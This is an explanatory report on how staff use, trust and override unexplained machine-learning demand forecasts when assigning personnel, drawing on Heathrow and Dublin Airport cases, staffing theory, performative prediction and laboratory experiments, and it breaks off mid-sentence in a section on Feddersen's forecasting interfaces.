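# How staff rely on unexplained AI forecasts when they assign personnel

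## How a forecast becomes a staffing decision

Demand forecasting for staffing means predicting how many people will arrive, or how much work will come in, and using the prediction to decide how many workers to put where. Airports do this for security lanes and passport desks, hospitals for nurses on a ward, shops for tills, warehouses for packing stations and police forces for patrols. Planners long worked from past averages and spreadsheets, but some now use machine-learning models, which fit patterns in large sets of past records. According to the National Academies' *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Airport Industry* (2026), some airports have begun using AI, but most still rely on traditional systems.

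The person who acts on a forecast often did not build it. A security supervisor may see only a prediction of 750 passengers between eight and nine o'clock, or a recommendation to open a fifth lane. An unexplained forecast is a predicted number or recommended action shown without its inputs, reasons or uncertainty. The model behind it may be simple or very complicated.

### From passengers to lanes

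A planner predicts arrivals or workload, converts the prediction into the number of staff needed, compares that number with the roster, and then moves, calls in or releases people. Suppose one security lane can screen 150 passengers an hour. The checkpoint needs 600 / 150 = 4 lanes if the forecast is 600 passengers an hour, and a fifth if the forecast is 750. With a forecast of 750, someone has to find another crew if the roster covers only four lanes. If it covers six, the supervisor can release a crew or send it to another checkpoint.

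Supervisors can't open part of a lane, so some forecast errors do no harm. Forecasts of 460 and 590 passengers both require four lanes. A forecast of 610 strictly requires five, though a sensible supervisor might open four and let ten people wait. A forecast's accuracy in passengers is therefore only a rough guide to how good the resulting staffing will be.

The figure of 150 is also an estimate, and real rates vary. Dublin Airport's management told a committee of the Irish parliament that each lane handles about 200 passengers an hour (Oireachtas, 2022). *Forecasting Airport Transfer Passenger Flow Using Real-Time Data and Machine Learning* (Guo, Grushka-Cockayne and De Reyck, 2020) uses Heathrow's figures of 35 passengers per security lane and 12 per immigration desk every 15 minutes, or 140 and 48 an hour.

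Even a good forecast can lead to poor staffing if it is converted into staff numbers incorrectly. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses a computer model to allocate screening officers to nearly 440 airports, then adjusts the allocations by hand for leave, training and local conditions. *Aviation Security* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a checkpoint where pillars and curves kept the lanes below the speed the model assumed, so the airport obtained an exception. In a larger error, the TSA assumed that 50% of passengers would use expedited screening in 2016, but only 27% did. Long queues formed that spring. In May, about 22% of passengers in standard screening at Chicago O'Hare waited more than 30 minutes, compared with none a year earlier. GAO does not estimate how much of the queuing the wrong assumption caused. For 2017, the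 TSA replaced the assumption with data from each airport.

Dublin Airport's security problems on Sunday 29 May 2022 came from its roster, and a better passenger forecast would not have allowed it to open any more lanes. Management told the Oireachtas committee that it had rostered 200 security officers, with 24 supervisors and coordinators, to handle 50,000 departing passengers. Thirty-seven of the officers were missing: 17 were recruits listed as available before they had obtained their certificates, and 20 were absent from work. The airport could not open six lanes, so it lost 30% of its capacity in the first wave of departures and was 1,200 passengers an hour short. More than 1,000 people missed flights, according to The Irish Times' *Bank holiday travellers face one-hour queue to get through security* (2022). A similar number of passengers had passed through on the Friday before without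 undue delay.

### Weeks ahead, a day ahead, within minutes

Managers have the most freedom but the weakest information when they plan staffing weeks or months ahead. They can still hire and train people, set shift patterns, and schedule leave, with only flight schedules, past seasons and general expectations about traffic to guide them. Dublin Airport planned to handle 2022 with 75% of its pre-pandemic workforce. The Irish Times' *Dublin Airport to hire more security officers amid queue chaos fallout* (2022) reported that traffic reached about 90% of its pre-pandemic level. The airport could not correct the error quickly. It had recruited 150 officers since the end of April, but at the start of June management expected to need another month to have all the extra officers trained and working.

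A day ahead, planners have a firmer flight schedule and know more about who is available. They can offer overtime, change a shift or ask part-time staff to come in, but they can no longer train anyone. Some hospitals plan for this later decision by rostering nurses in two stages, setting a base level first and adding nurses close to the shift. Heathrow's older system for transfer passengers produced its forecast the day before, using historical averages and the expected schedule of arriving flights but no data on the passengers actually on their way.

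Within the last hour or so, managers can see late aircraft, growing queues and absent colleagues, but they can only redeploy people who are already at work. Officials at one US airport told GAO that they moved officers between terminals about 40 times a day. At Heathrow such a move usually takes more than half an hour, so a warning 15 minutes before a surge is too late for one, though it may leave enough time to open a lane with staff who are nearby. Qualifications also limit who can be moved. Dublin had more than 400 office staff and managers helping its front line in 2022, but they could not readily replace the certified officers needed to run a lane.

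Authority matters as well as time, because the same forecast can justify an order in one part of the terminal but only a request in another. Heathrow's security flow manager decides how many lanes to open and whether to shift staff between terminals. The passenger flow manager, who watches for congestion across the transfer journey, can only recommend that the Border Force add people at immigration. *London Heathrow* (Beresford, 2020), written by the airport's head of data, noted that the Border Force and the baggage and ground handlers did much of their planning separately, without a view of the whole operation.

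### Heathrow's forecast of transfer passengers

Heathrow's newer system covers passengers who land on an international flight and connect to another flight at Terminal 5. Before Heathrow introduced it, the security flow manager watched the halls on camera and often spotted congestion too late to move anyone. Robinson's *Terminal Problem* gives the manager's usual limit as 15 minutes in a security queue, and a passenger who waits longer counts as a breach.

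Guo and colleagues built the system from about 3.7 million passenger records from 2015. They first predicted how long each passenger would take to get from the aircraft's gate to the conformance desk, a boarding-pass check just before immigration and security. They used a regression tree, a model that sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the passenger arrived at Terminal 5, flew in economy class, or flew in from an EU country. The tree uses 17 inputs and sorts passengers into 2,569 groups. The prediction for a new passenger is the spread of past connection times in that passenger's group.

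The next stage turns individual journeys into a crowd. Suppose a passenger's aircraft parks at 10:00, and that 25% of comparable passengers took less than 20 minutes to reach the desk while 60% took less than 35. The chance that this passenger arrives between 10:20 and 10:35 is 60% − 25% = 35%. In general, if *F* is the predicted distribution of a passenger's connection time and *t* the time the aircraft parks, the probability of arriving between times *a* and *b* is

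*p* = *F*(*b* − *t*) − *F*(*a* − *t*).

Adding up *p* over all passengers gives the expected number at the desk in that interval.

The spread around that number is harder to estimate, because people travel in groups and leave the same aircraft together. If 200 passengers each have a 30% chance of arriving in a given quarter-hour, the expected number is 60. If they arrived independently, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from that average, would be √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6. With a correlation of 0.05 between every pair of arrivals, it rises to about 21, more than half of what a Heathrow security lane can process in the same time. When Guo and colleagues treated passengers as independent, the predicted ranges were too narrow, so they simulated arrivals with a correlation among passengers on the same flight and tuned its strength on past data.

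The system forecasts a distribution of arrivals instead of a single value such as 60. The prototype's charts showed the median and a 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the actual number with 90% probability. The system has run at Heathrow since 2017. Every 15 minutes, it forecasts arrivals for the next 90 minutes. The 90-minute window depends on airlines' messages about transfer passengers, which reach Heathrow more than 90 minutes before arrival for 88% of travellers. Missing messages can make the forecast too low. Managers can feed the forecasts into the airport's lane-planning tool and adjust staffing at immigration and security. Which value in the distribution they should staff for depends on whether an idle lane or a long queue would be worse.

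The evidence for the system concerns its forecasts. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air-traffic research partnership, describes an eight-hour live trial on 19 July 2016 in which the team checked predictions against camera views of Terminal 5. In July and August 2017, the new forecasts of passenger flow had 25% less error than the previous system's. Guo and colleagues also estimated that the system would cut the combined cost of staffing and understaffing by 12% to 54% compared with the older methods. To get that estimate, they replayed past data and assumed that managers open the cost-minimising number of desks and lanes in every quarter-hour. Real managers may act later or disagree with the number, and some will have no staff available.

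University College London's *Using real-time analytics to improve passenger flows at London Heathrow Airport* lists real-time staffing among the system's uses. Its evidence is the accuracy tests, the replayed data and testimonials. Guo and colleagues report shorter queues but give no before-and-after measurements. Neither account records how often managers followed, changed or ignored a forecast.

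### What Dublin's users need besides the number

Dublin Airport predicts passenger numbers from flight schedules, arrival patterns and the season, then uses the predictions to recommend how many security lanes to open and how many staff to roster. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Optimizing Staff Rostering with Prediction Models*, a case study of the airport, the predictions go straight into the rostering software, which also accounts for shift lengths and staff preferences. A supervisor may therefore see only the resulting list of shifts and not the predicted passenger numbers.

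The difficulties listed in the case study show that users need more than the forecast number. They need to know whether a model tends to predict too many passengers or too few. Two models can have the same average error, but if one usually predicts too many and the other too few, only the second regularly leaves people queueing. Users also need to know how much caution the forecast already includes, since some models are more risk averse and recommend more staff. A supervisor who expects 600 passengers but sees a padded forecast of 750 might add another lane for safety and open six lanes when four would be enough.

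Staffing decisions also depend on the queue-time target. The Irish Aviation Authority requires security queues at Dublin to stay within 20 minutes at least 70% of the time and never to exceed 30 minutes. The airport forgoes €0.01 per passenger for each day on which the longest queue runs between 30 and 45 minutes. Long queues in a single half-hour can trigger that penalty even if the forecast for the whole day was exactly right. This is one reason the analysts had to choose measures that meant something to the security operation, and explain over- and under-forecasting to the people using them.

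Users should know when past data is no longer a good guide. After the pandemic, Dublin's analysts gave more weight to recent data because older patterns no longer predicted demand. Staff can also check a forecast during the day. In *How Microsoft and DAA use AI to innovate the airport passenger's journey*, a Microsoft-sponsored article in The Irish Times, the airport said that it predicted arrivals in five-minute blocks and compared them with actual numbers, and that expert judgement was still necessary. Someone must be responsible for that judgement, and the Transportation Research Board's requirements include named individuals who answer for what follows from a forecast, such as waiting times.

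Security staff at Dublin were more cautious than other users and slower to adopt the forecasts. Employees who had a personal stake in the forecasting grew more confident in the models over time. The case study does not measure whether this confidence led them to follow the forecasts more closely when assigning staff. Queue results have improved since. The Irish Aviation Authority's *Aviation Regulator Confirms Continued Service Quality Performance Improvement at Dublin Airport* (2026) counts 20 days of missed targets in 2023, five in 2024 and none in 2025. The regulator does not attribute the improvement to forecasting, and the recruitment that began before 2023 is another obvious explanation.

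### Trust, reliance and override

Trust is a person's belief that a forecast is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, and researchers measure it by how far the decision follows the forecast. A person can have one without the other. A supervisor who doubts a forecast of 750 may open the fifth lane anyway to avoid blame, while a colleague who believes it may be unable to open the lane because no certified officers are left.

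Private information is something the decision-maker knows that is missing from the model's data. Suppose the model predicts 600 passengers, the recommended staffing is four lanes, and a supervisor has just heard that a diverted flight will send another 150 passengers through security. An override is any human change to a forecast or to the staffing level recommended from it, so the supervisor could override by raising the forecast to 750 or by opening a fifth lane without changing the forecast. Keeping to four lanes despite the news would be over-reliance, which means following a forecast when one's own knowledge would have led to a better decision.

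Under-reliance means departing from a forecast when following it would have led to a better decision. Suppose the model predicts 750 people, but the hall looks quiet at 7:45, so the supervisor opens only four lanes. If 750 people come, 150 will still be waiting when the hour ends.

Adherence is the share of recommendations that staff carry out, or how closely actual staffing matches the recommended level. It is easy to calculate from records but can be misleading. On 29 May 2022, Dublin Airport had 37 fewer officers than planned. A log of staffing levels would show low adherence, although nobody had rejected a forecast. Anyone at the airport who knew that the 17 recruits still lacked certificates had private information about the supply of officers, which can matter as much as information about passengers.

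### Why a forecast arrives without reasons

A forecast may be unexplained because the model is too complex to follow, because the interface omits the reasons, or because nobody trained the staff to understand it. The article *How the machine thinks*, on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, draws a related distinction between deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from machine learning itself. An interface may omit the reasons because the software supplier keeps them secret or because its designers never thought to include them.

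Heathrow's model is only mildly complex. Anyone could trace one passenger's prediction through the tree by answering at most 14 questions. The forecast for a quarter-hour, however, combines many such predictions with simulated correlations, so it can't be traced through a short series of questions. To explain the model, Guo and colleagues cut the tree down to 16 groups and seven main factors, including arrival terminal, travel class and time of day. Heathrow forecasts with the full version because the shorter one is slightly less accurate, so the seven factors give managers only a simplified account of how their forecasts are produced.

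An interface can leave out the reasons for a forecast even when the model is simple. The prototype's passenger-flow output gave a range for each quarter-hour but did not list the flights behind a peak. Adding a line that attributed most of the peak to two late aircraft would have required no change to the model.

Staff may lack training in a planning process even when its calculations are simple. Beresford describes an older process at Heathrow in which staff extracted data by hand, formatted it in Excel and loaded it into purpose-built planning models. Eventually, few colleagues knew how the process worked or how to fix it. For the newer system, the project team spent a day with each group in the operations centre, presenting the model and discussing its uses. Robinson reports that the factors the model identified largely matched those that experienced staff already considered important.

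## Theory: when staff should follow or override a forecast

A manager must still choose one staffing level, even when a forecast gives the whole range of possible demand. Operations researchers treat this choice as a newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. *Robust Dynamic Staffing with Predictions* (Feng, Manshadi and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888.

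### Staffing for unequal costs

Let *c*<sub>u</sub> be the cost of one unit too little capacity and *c*<sub>o</sub> the cost of one unit too much. A manager has planned *q* units and is considering one more. The extra unit saves *c*<sub>u</sub> if demand turns out to be higher than *q*, and otherwise stands idle and costs *c*<sub>o</sub>. If *F*(*q*) is the probability that demand is *q* or less, the extra unit is worth adding as long as

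*c*<sub>u</sub>[1 − *F*(*q*)] > *c*<sub>o</sub>*F*(*q*).

The two sides become equal when

*F*(*q*) = *c*<sub>u</sub> / (*c*<sub>u</sub> + *c*<sub>o</sub>),

so the manager should staff to that quantile of demand. With equal costs this is the median.

Suppose a warehouse's need for workers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a missing worker costs three times as much as an idle one. The ratio is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the warehouse should plan for the 75th percentile of need. That percentile lies 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, at 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113.5 workers.

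Suppose the software does this calculation and displays only "113.5". A manager who mistakes this for average demand, and knows that shortages are expensive, adds the margin of 13.5 again and plans for 127. That is the 91st percentile of demand, which would be the right level only if a missing worker cost about ten times as much as an idle one. If an idle worker costs €100 a shift and a missing one €300, the expected cost is about €3,190 when the warehouse staffs to the mean, €2,540 at 113.5 and €3,030 at 127. The second margin cancels about three-quarters of the saving from the first. A label saying whether the number is average demand or a recommended staffing level would prevent the mistake.

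The rule assumes that every missing unit costs the same. This is often untrue of queues, where ten people more than a lane can handle is a nuisance, but 300 more can make people miss flights. A penalty can also jump, as Dublin Airport's does once a queue passes 30 minutes. In such cases a manager has to compare the expected cost of each possible number of lanes.

### When private information justifies an override

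The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the classic argument for overriding a prediction. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should disregard the prediction, because broken legs are too rare for the formula's data to reflect them, and their effect on an evening out is large and obvious. A supervisor's feeling that Tuesdays are busy is a much weaker reason to override a forecast, because past records already contain hundreds of Tuesdays.

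The diverted flight described earlier is a broken leg in this sense if the model's forecast of 600 passengers leaves out the 150 on board. But the model may already have received the new schedule and included them in a forecast of 750. A supervisor who then adds the 150 again plans for 900 and opens a sixth lane that isn't needed. People in experiments often split the difference between advice and their own estimate. A supervisor who did so here would plan for 675 passengers in the first case and 825 in the second, though 750 is right in both.

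With an unexplained forecast, the supervisor can't tell these cases apart. Telling users which inputs a model takes into account (feature transparency) would help, but the supervisor also needs to know when those inputs were last updated. At Heathrow, the 7:45 forecast can't include news that arrives at 7:50, and the next forecast might not include it either.

Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, work out general conditions under which a person's knowledge improves on an algorithm. In their model, a manager only sets an upper limit on the algorithm's output, so the final decision is min(*X*<sub>a</sub>, *X*<sub>h</sub>), where *X*<sub>a</sub> is the output and *X*<sub>h</sub> the limit. In their example, software recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon. The station manager, who knows that a nearby competitor charges $4.80, caps the price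 at $5.00.

The manager's limit usually adds nothing if the algorithm approaches the best decision as data accumulate and the limit does not improve with data. Chen and colleagues find that the limit can help when the algorithm has no information about competitors, when its model of how price affects demand is wrong, or when its data contain errors. They analyse these cases using linear regression, a much simpler method than many commercial systems use. At an airport, the data error might be a booking feed that still counts a cancelled flight. A supervisor who knew the most passengers the checkpoint had ever received in an hour could cap the forecast at that number without finding the error.

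A cap requires little knowledge of the model, but staff can't use it to enter news such as "150 more than expected". Chen and colleagues cite research on predicting how long surgeries take, in which Ibrahim and co-authors recommend asking people how much to adjust for their private information instead of asking for their own forecast. A supervisor would then enter "diverted flight, 150 passengers" and leave the rest of the estimate to the model. The software could check whether the flight was already in its data before adding the passengers to the estimate.

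### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose a system predicts at 7:30 a 30-minute security queue for eight o'clock. The supervisor opens an extra lane, and the queue is 8 minutes. The log records a 22-minute error, even though the forecast may have been exactly right for the queue without the extra lane.

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic forecasts as an example of predictions that can make themselves wrong, and traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would act on them. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that a forecaster could in principle find a prediction that would still be correct after people reacted to it.

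That answer works if people respond gradually. Suppose the queue would be 30 minutes without action, and supervisors add enough staff to shorten the queue by half a minute for every minute in the forecast. A forecast of 20 minutes then comes true, because the queue is 30 − 20/2 = 20 minutes. But supervisors open whole lanes. If they open one whenever the forecast exceeds 15 minutes, any forecast above 15 leads to an 8-minute queue and any other forecast leads to a 30-minute queue, so no single-number forecast can come true.

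Accuracy would be a poor goal anyway, since the self-consistent forecast of 20 minutes leaves people standing for 20 minutes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows a more extreme case, in which predictions can perfectly match the average outcomes they cause while explaining none of the variation. If supervisors always reacted so that every hour had a 10% chance of a long queue, a forecast of 10% for every hour would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide where to send a crew.

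Self-defeating forecasts can damage trust because they look wrong when staff act on them successfully. A supervisor who sees a series of 22-minute misses may decide to ignore the next warning. The queue then reaches the predicted 30 minutes, and the log records no error. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same problem with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. They argue that the models whose warnings lead to the best treatment may have the worst measured accuracy, and that clinicians may stop using them. Their argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of clinicians' trust.

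In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how acting on a model's warnings affects its measured accuracy. They took a published hospital model and its patient records, then relabelled some patients as if warnings had led to treatment that prevented harm. Measured accuracy fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and effective, though the model's predictions never changed. A hospital that relied on the accuracy figures alone might replace a good model.

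The proposed correction is to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose a system warns of long queues in 20 of the week's hours, staff open extra lanes each time, and only four of those hours have long queues. The warnings look 20% accurate. If the extra lanes prevented 12 long queues, the actual accuracy is (4 + 12) / 20 = 80%. Estimating the 12 is hard because it requires a sound causal estimate of how an extra lane affects queues. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes, so it could assess warnings that a queue will pass 15 minutes but not a forecast of its length. Hours without a warning are easier to judge, as long as warnings are the only way the system affects staffing.

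Good accuracy after launch doesn't prove that a model is beneficial either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while its use does harm. For example, a shop's system might predict a quiet afternoon, so the manager sends staff home. Customers then see the queue and leave, and the low sales recorded at the till match the forecast.

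Retraining can build these effects into the next model. In the airport example, the new data contain 8-minute queues at eight o'clock, so the retrained model predicts 8 minutes, nobody opens the extra lane, and the queue returns to 30 minutes. Researchers describe this as a shift in the data. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on a fixed distribution *D*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses performative risk, which is the average error on *D*(*θ*), the distribution that arises once people act on a model with parameters *θ*.

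Scotland's health service faced this when it updated SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see version 3, and might act on it, when the developers built version 4. By preventing admissions, doctors could therefore have made high-risk patients look safer in the new data.

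Adding the number of open lanes as an input may not solve the problem. Supervisors open more lanes when they expect crowds, so past records may show long queues and many open lanes together. A model trained on those records could predict that opening a lane lengthens the queue. Ansari and colleagues warn of the same reversal with medical treatments, which doctors give mostly to sicker patients.

A better remedy is to make a separate forecast for each action, such as "30 minutes with four lanes, 8 minutes with five". According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), this requires that the queue depend on the forecast only through the number of lanes, so that the forecast no longer affects its own target. An evaluator can check only the forecast for the action that staff took, and forecasts for the other actions still require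 good causal estimates. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest randomly assigning hospital units to use a model or go without it, which would measure its benefit directly.

Airports can avoid much of this difficulty by judging forecasts of how many passengers will arrive. Opening a security lane shortens the queue but has little effect on the number of passengers who join it, so Heathrow's forecasts of transfer passengers are far easier to check than forecasts of waiting times would be.

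### Advice for staff who may not follow it

Software that recommends staffing levels usually works on the assumption that staff will carry them out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, suppose instead that staff follow each recommendation with probability *θ* and otherwise do what they did before the software arrived. If a policy *π* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, what staff actually do is

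*π*<sub>eff</sub> = *θπ*<sub>alg</sub> + (1 − *θ*)*π*<sub>base</sub>,

where *π*<sub>alg</sub> is the recommended policy and *π*<sub>base</sub> the old one. The aim is to find the recommendations that give the best results after this mixing.

The distinction matters when a plan has several steps. Suppose a system recommends lending a screening crew to another terminal at nine and recalling it at ten, before a peak. Under the old practice, crews stay where they are. The loan gains €100 if the crew comes back and loses €1,000 if it doesn't. At an adherence rate of *θ*, the expected gain is *θ*[100*θ* − 1,000(1 − *θ*)], which is positive only if *θ* is above about 91%. At 80% adherence, the airport loses an average of €96 compared with receiving no advice. The loss occurs when a supervisor sends the crew away as recommended but then follows the old practice and leaves it there.

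Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that losses of this kind can be arbitrarily large. They also simulated decisions about when to repair a machine. When the old habit was never to repair it, advice designed for perfect adherence did up to 13.34% worse than advice adjusted for partial adherence. With a more sensible old habit, the largest loss was 4.01%. The 13.34% loss therefore depends on a bad old habit as well as imperfect adherence. Above 88% adherence, the two kinds of advice were identical.

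A staffing system needs no adjustment if each decision affects only its own shift. The best recommendation is then the same for every *θ*, and partial adherence just reduces the benefit. Otherwise, a planner who is unsure of *θ* can get the best worst-case result by designing for the lowest plausible value. Even that value can be hard to estimate, because when the recommendation matches the old practice, planners can't tell from the records whether anyone followed it.

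The model leaves out why staff override the advice. Staff deviate only by returning to old habits, and *θ* stays the same however well or badly the advice turns out. The model doesn't distinguish a supervisor who overrides because a flight was diverted from one who overrides because they dislike computers. If the recommendation is optimal in the model, an override cannot improve on it, so the theory is a poor guide to how much discretion to give staff who have good private information.

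### Staffing from a series of prediction intervals

Feng and colleagues studied how to staff a shift when forecasts improve as it approaches but fewer workers remain available. They worked with Amazon's last-mile delivery operation, which plans staffing over several weeks and can hire gig workers close to the day. Their method uses a new prediction interval for demand each day, from *L*<sub>t</sub> to *R*<sub>t</sub>, and needs no probabilities within it, which suits a company that combines several machine-learning forecasts. The simplest version assumes that every interval contains the true demand, that planners know how wide future intervals could be and how fast workers will become unavailable, and that nobody can cancel a hire.

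The planner limits total hires by day *t* to

*L*<sub>t</sub> + *Γ*/*c*<sub>o</sub>,

where *Γ* is the highest overstaffing cost the planner will risk. Even if demand falls to the bottom of the interval, the excess can't cost more than *Γ*. Within that limit, the planner hires as early as possible, because waiting only reduces the supply of workers. The best *Γ* normally makes the worst overstaffing cost equal to the worst understaffing cost.

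For example, a depot might need between 90 and 120 workers tomorrow, and a missing worker might cost it as much as a spare one. It can hire up to 120 people today, but half of those it doesn't hire will be unavailable tomorrow, when it will receive a forecast range no more than 10 workers wide. If it hires no one today, it can hire only 60 people tomorrow and could be 60 short, whereas if it hires all 120 today, it could have 30 too many.

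The best plan is to hire 100 people today, because no other plan guarantees a smaller error. If tomorrow's interval is 110 to 120, the depot hires the 10 people still available and is at most 10 short. If the interval is 90 to 100, it hires nobody else and has at most 10 too many.

In the simplest case, with one interval, no later forecast and plenty of workers, the best staffing level is *L* + (*R* − *L*) × *c*<sub>u</sub>/(*c*<sub>u</sub> + *c*<sub>o</sub>), which uses the cost ratio from the newsvendor rule. If a shortage is three times as costly as a surplus, the best level for a range of 90 to 120 is three-quarters of the way up, at 112.5 workers.

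Feng and colleagues extend the method to several groups of workers, several sites and hires that can be cancelled at a cost, and prove that it gives the lowest possible worst-case cost. In simulations of 14-day planning with synthetic data, its average cost was 5.6% lower than that of an approximate method that estimated probabilities from samples, and it ran about 18,000 times faster. Simple rules based directly on machine-learning point forecasts cost nearly five times as much.

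The guarantee requires more reliable intervals than many forecasting systems provide. If each of 14 daily intervals had a 10% chance of missing the true demand, and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 77%. The theory allows for some misses but assumes they are rare.

The model excludes human discretion, so the algorithm's hires go ahead without any manager adding private information or a second safety margin. It treats workers only as a supply that shrinks at a known rate. Planners can allow for uncertain attendance by using the lowest plausible figure. To do that in May 2022, Dublin Airport would have had to foresee that 37 officers might be missing.

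### Choosing which features to show

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose showing people a few facts about the case in place of a forecast or recommendation. The algorithm has access to all the facts but can display at most *k*, because people have limited time. At a checkpoint, it might show that two aircraft are late and that a school holiday is starting. The person estimates the facts that aren't shown, adds any private information and decides.

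The best selection of facts to display depends on how the reader interprets it. A naive reader takes the displayed facts at face value, while a sophisticated reader also draws conclusions from why the algorithm chose them. Suppose two aircraft are each equally likely to be late or on time, and the screen has room for only one. The designer could show aircraft A when both have the same status and aircraft B when they differ. A sophisticated reader who knows this rule can work out the status of both aircraft from the one shown. A naive reader who sees that A is late still thinks B has a 50% chance of being late.

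Guo and Spiess show that a display designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Finding the best display for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. For naive readers and a small fixed *k*, a computer can test every possible selection. If the features are independent yes-or-no facts and the aim is to reconstruct the whole case, the best display shows the most surprising ones. An airport display following this rule would leave out the 40 flights that are on time.

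A test of the idea used survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area and simulated readers who estimated each home's value and other characteristics. On a scale where showing nothing gives an error of 1, naive readers had an error of 0.16 when shown ten features chosen separately for each home, and 0.39 when shown the same ten for every home. Showing all 43 available features gave an error of 0.24. When the algorithm could stop early, it showed a median of 25 features and the error fell to 0.13.

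The comparison with showing everything is less relevant to staffing than it looks, because the algorithm selected features using each home's recorded value, which it had access to but could not display. It could therefore select facts that led the reader towards the right answer. A model predicting tomorrow's passenger numbers doesn't have the right answer, so it would have to select facts that support its own estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

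Both kinds of simulated reader share the designer's goals, know how features normally occur together and calculate probabilities correctly. Sophisticated readers with private information do at least as well on average as those without it, so a designer who doesn't know what that information is can safely plan for readers who have none. Guo and Spiess show that this guarantee doesn't apply to naive readers. Real supervisors may also misread an omission, particularly if an airport shows highlighted facts beside a forecast. A supervisor who doesn't see a diverted flight among those facts may assume the forecast leaves it out, and add 150 passengers to a number that already includes them.

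## Laboratory experiments on explaining forecasts

Guo and Spiess had to assume how readers would interpret a display. Psychologists and operations researchers have tested how people respond to forecasts. Their participants were mostly students and online workers who predicted exam results or sales for small bonuses, and none were asked to staff a shift.

### After people see a model make mistakes

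For decades, researchers tested whether statistical formulas predicted more accurately than experts. The formulas usually did, and a 2000 review of 136 studies found that their average advantage was 10%. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked why people so often choose the human forecaster anyway.

In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the correct answers. Others made 15 predictions themselves, either alone or alongside the model, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

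Most people who knew nothing about the model's record chose to use it, but those who had watched it perform were less likely to, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance algorithm aversion. They concluded from five studies that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The apparent 22-minute misses described earlier could therefore make supervisors reluctant to use a queue forecast that was right.

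Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), by contrast, report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They cite experiments by Dijkstra and co-authors in which participants agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human. The preference persisted after participants saw the system make mistakes. Staff may start with too much trust or too little, so a display that simply raises trust would help some of them and mislead others.

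Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people are more willing to use an imperfect model when they can make limited changes to its output. In the first of three studies, 288 participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, knowing that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts. Others could choose the model and then move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of its 20 forecasts. People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its output, and they made better forecasts as a result. In the second study, the size of the permitted change mattered surprisingly little. In the third, people who could make changes were more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model was superior.

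A staffing system could copy this limit by letting supervisors change its recommendation by at most one lane. In the experiment, participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, so the limits did not stop them from using information it lacked. But a supervisor who knows that two diverted flights will bring another 300 passengers may need two more lanes, which a one-lane limit would prevent.

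### Feddersen's three interfaces

People who can change a forecast do not necessarily know when they should. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, tested whether people make fewer and better changes when they can see how a forecast is put together.

Feddersen planned to recruit 240 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants worked in management or sales, or were students aiming for such jobs. Feddersen removed repeat participants and anyone who had finished in under three minutes, which left 230 people in the analysis. Each person acted as product manager for three foods sold by Walmart. For each food, they saw past daily sales and a 14-day forecast, changed the forecast if they wished, and approved it.

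The forecasts came from Prophet, a program that adds up separate effects:

*y*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) + *h*(*t*) + *ε*<sub>t</sub>.

Here *g* is the general level of sales, *s* the yearly and weekly patterns, *h* the effect of events such as holidays, and *ε* the error. For one product on Monday 30 May 2016, the level was 72. Prophet subtracted 28.4 because sales were low at that time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, then added 43.1 for Memorial Day. The forecast was 72 − 28.4 − 16.5 + 43.1, or about 70.

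The opaque interface showed only the 70. The transparent interface also showed the level and the three effects, after a short tutorial that built up the forecast step by step. Both let users drag the forecast for any day up or down. The adjustable interface also let users redraw the level, the yearly pattern and the weekly pattern, and the forecast changed to match.

Feddersen measured how much people changed the forecasts and whether the changes helped. Adjustment volume is the total change divided by the total change that would have made the forecast perfect:

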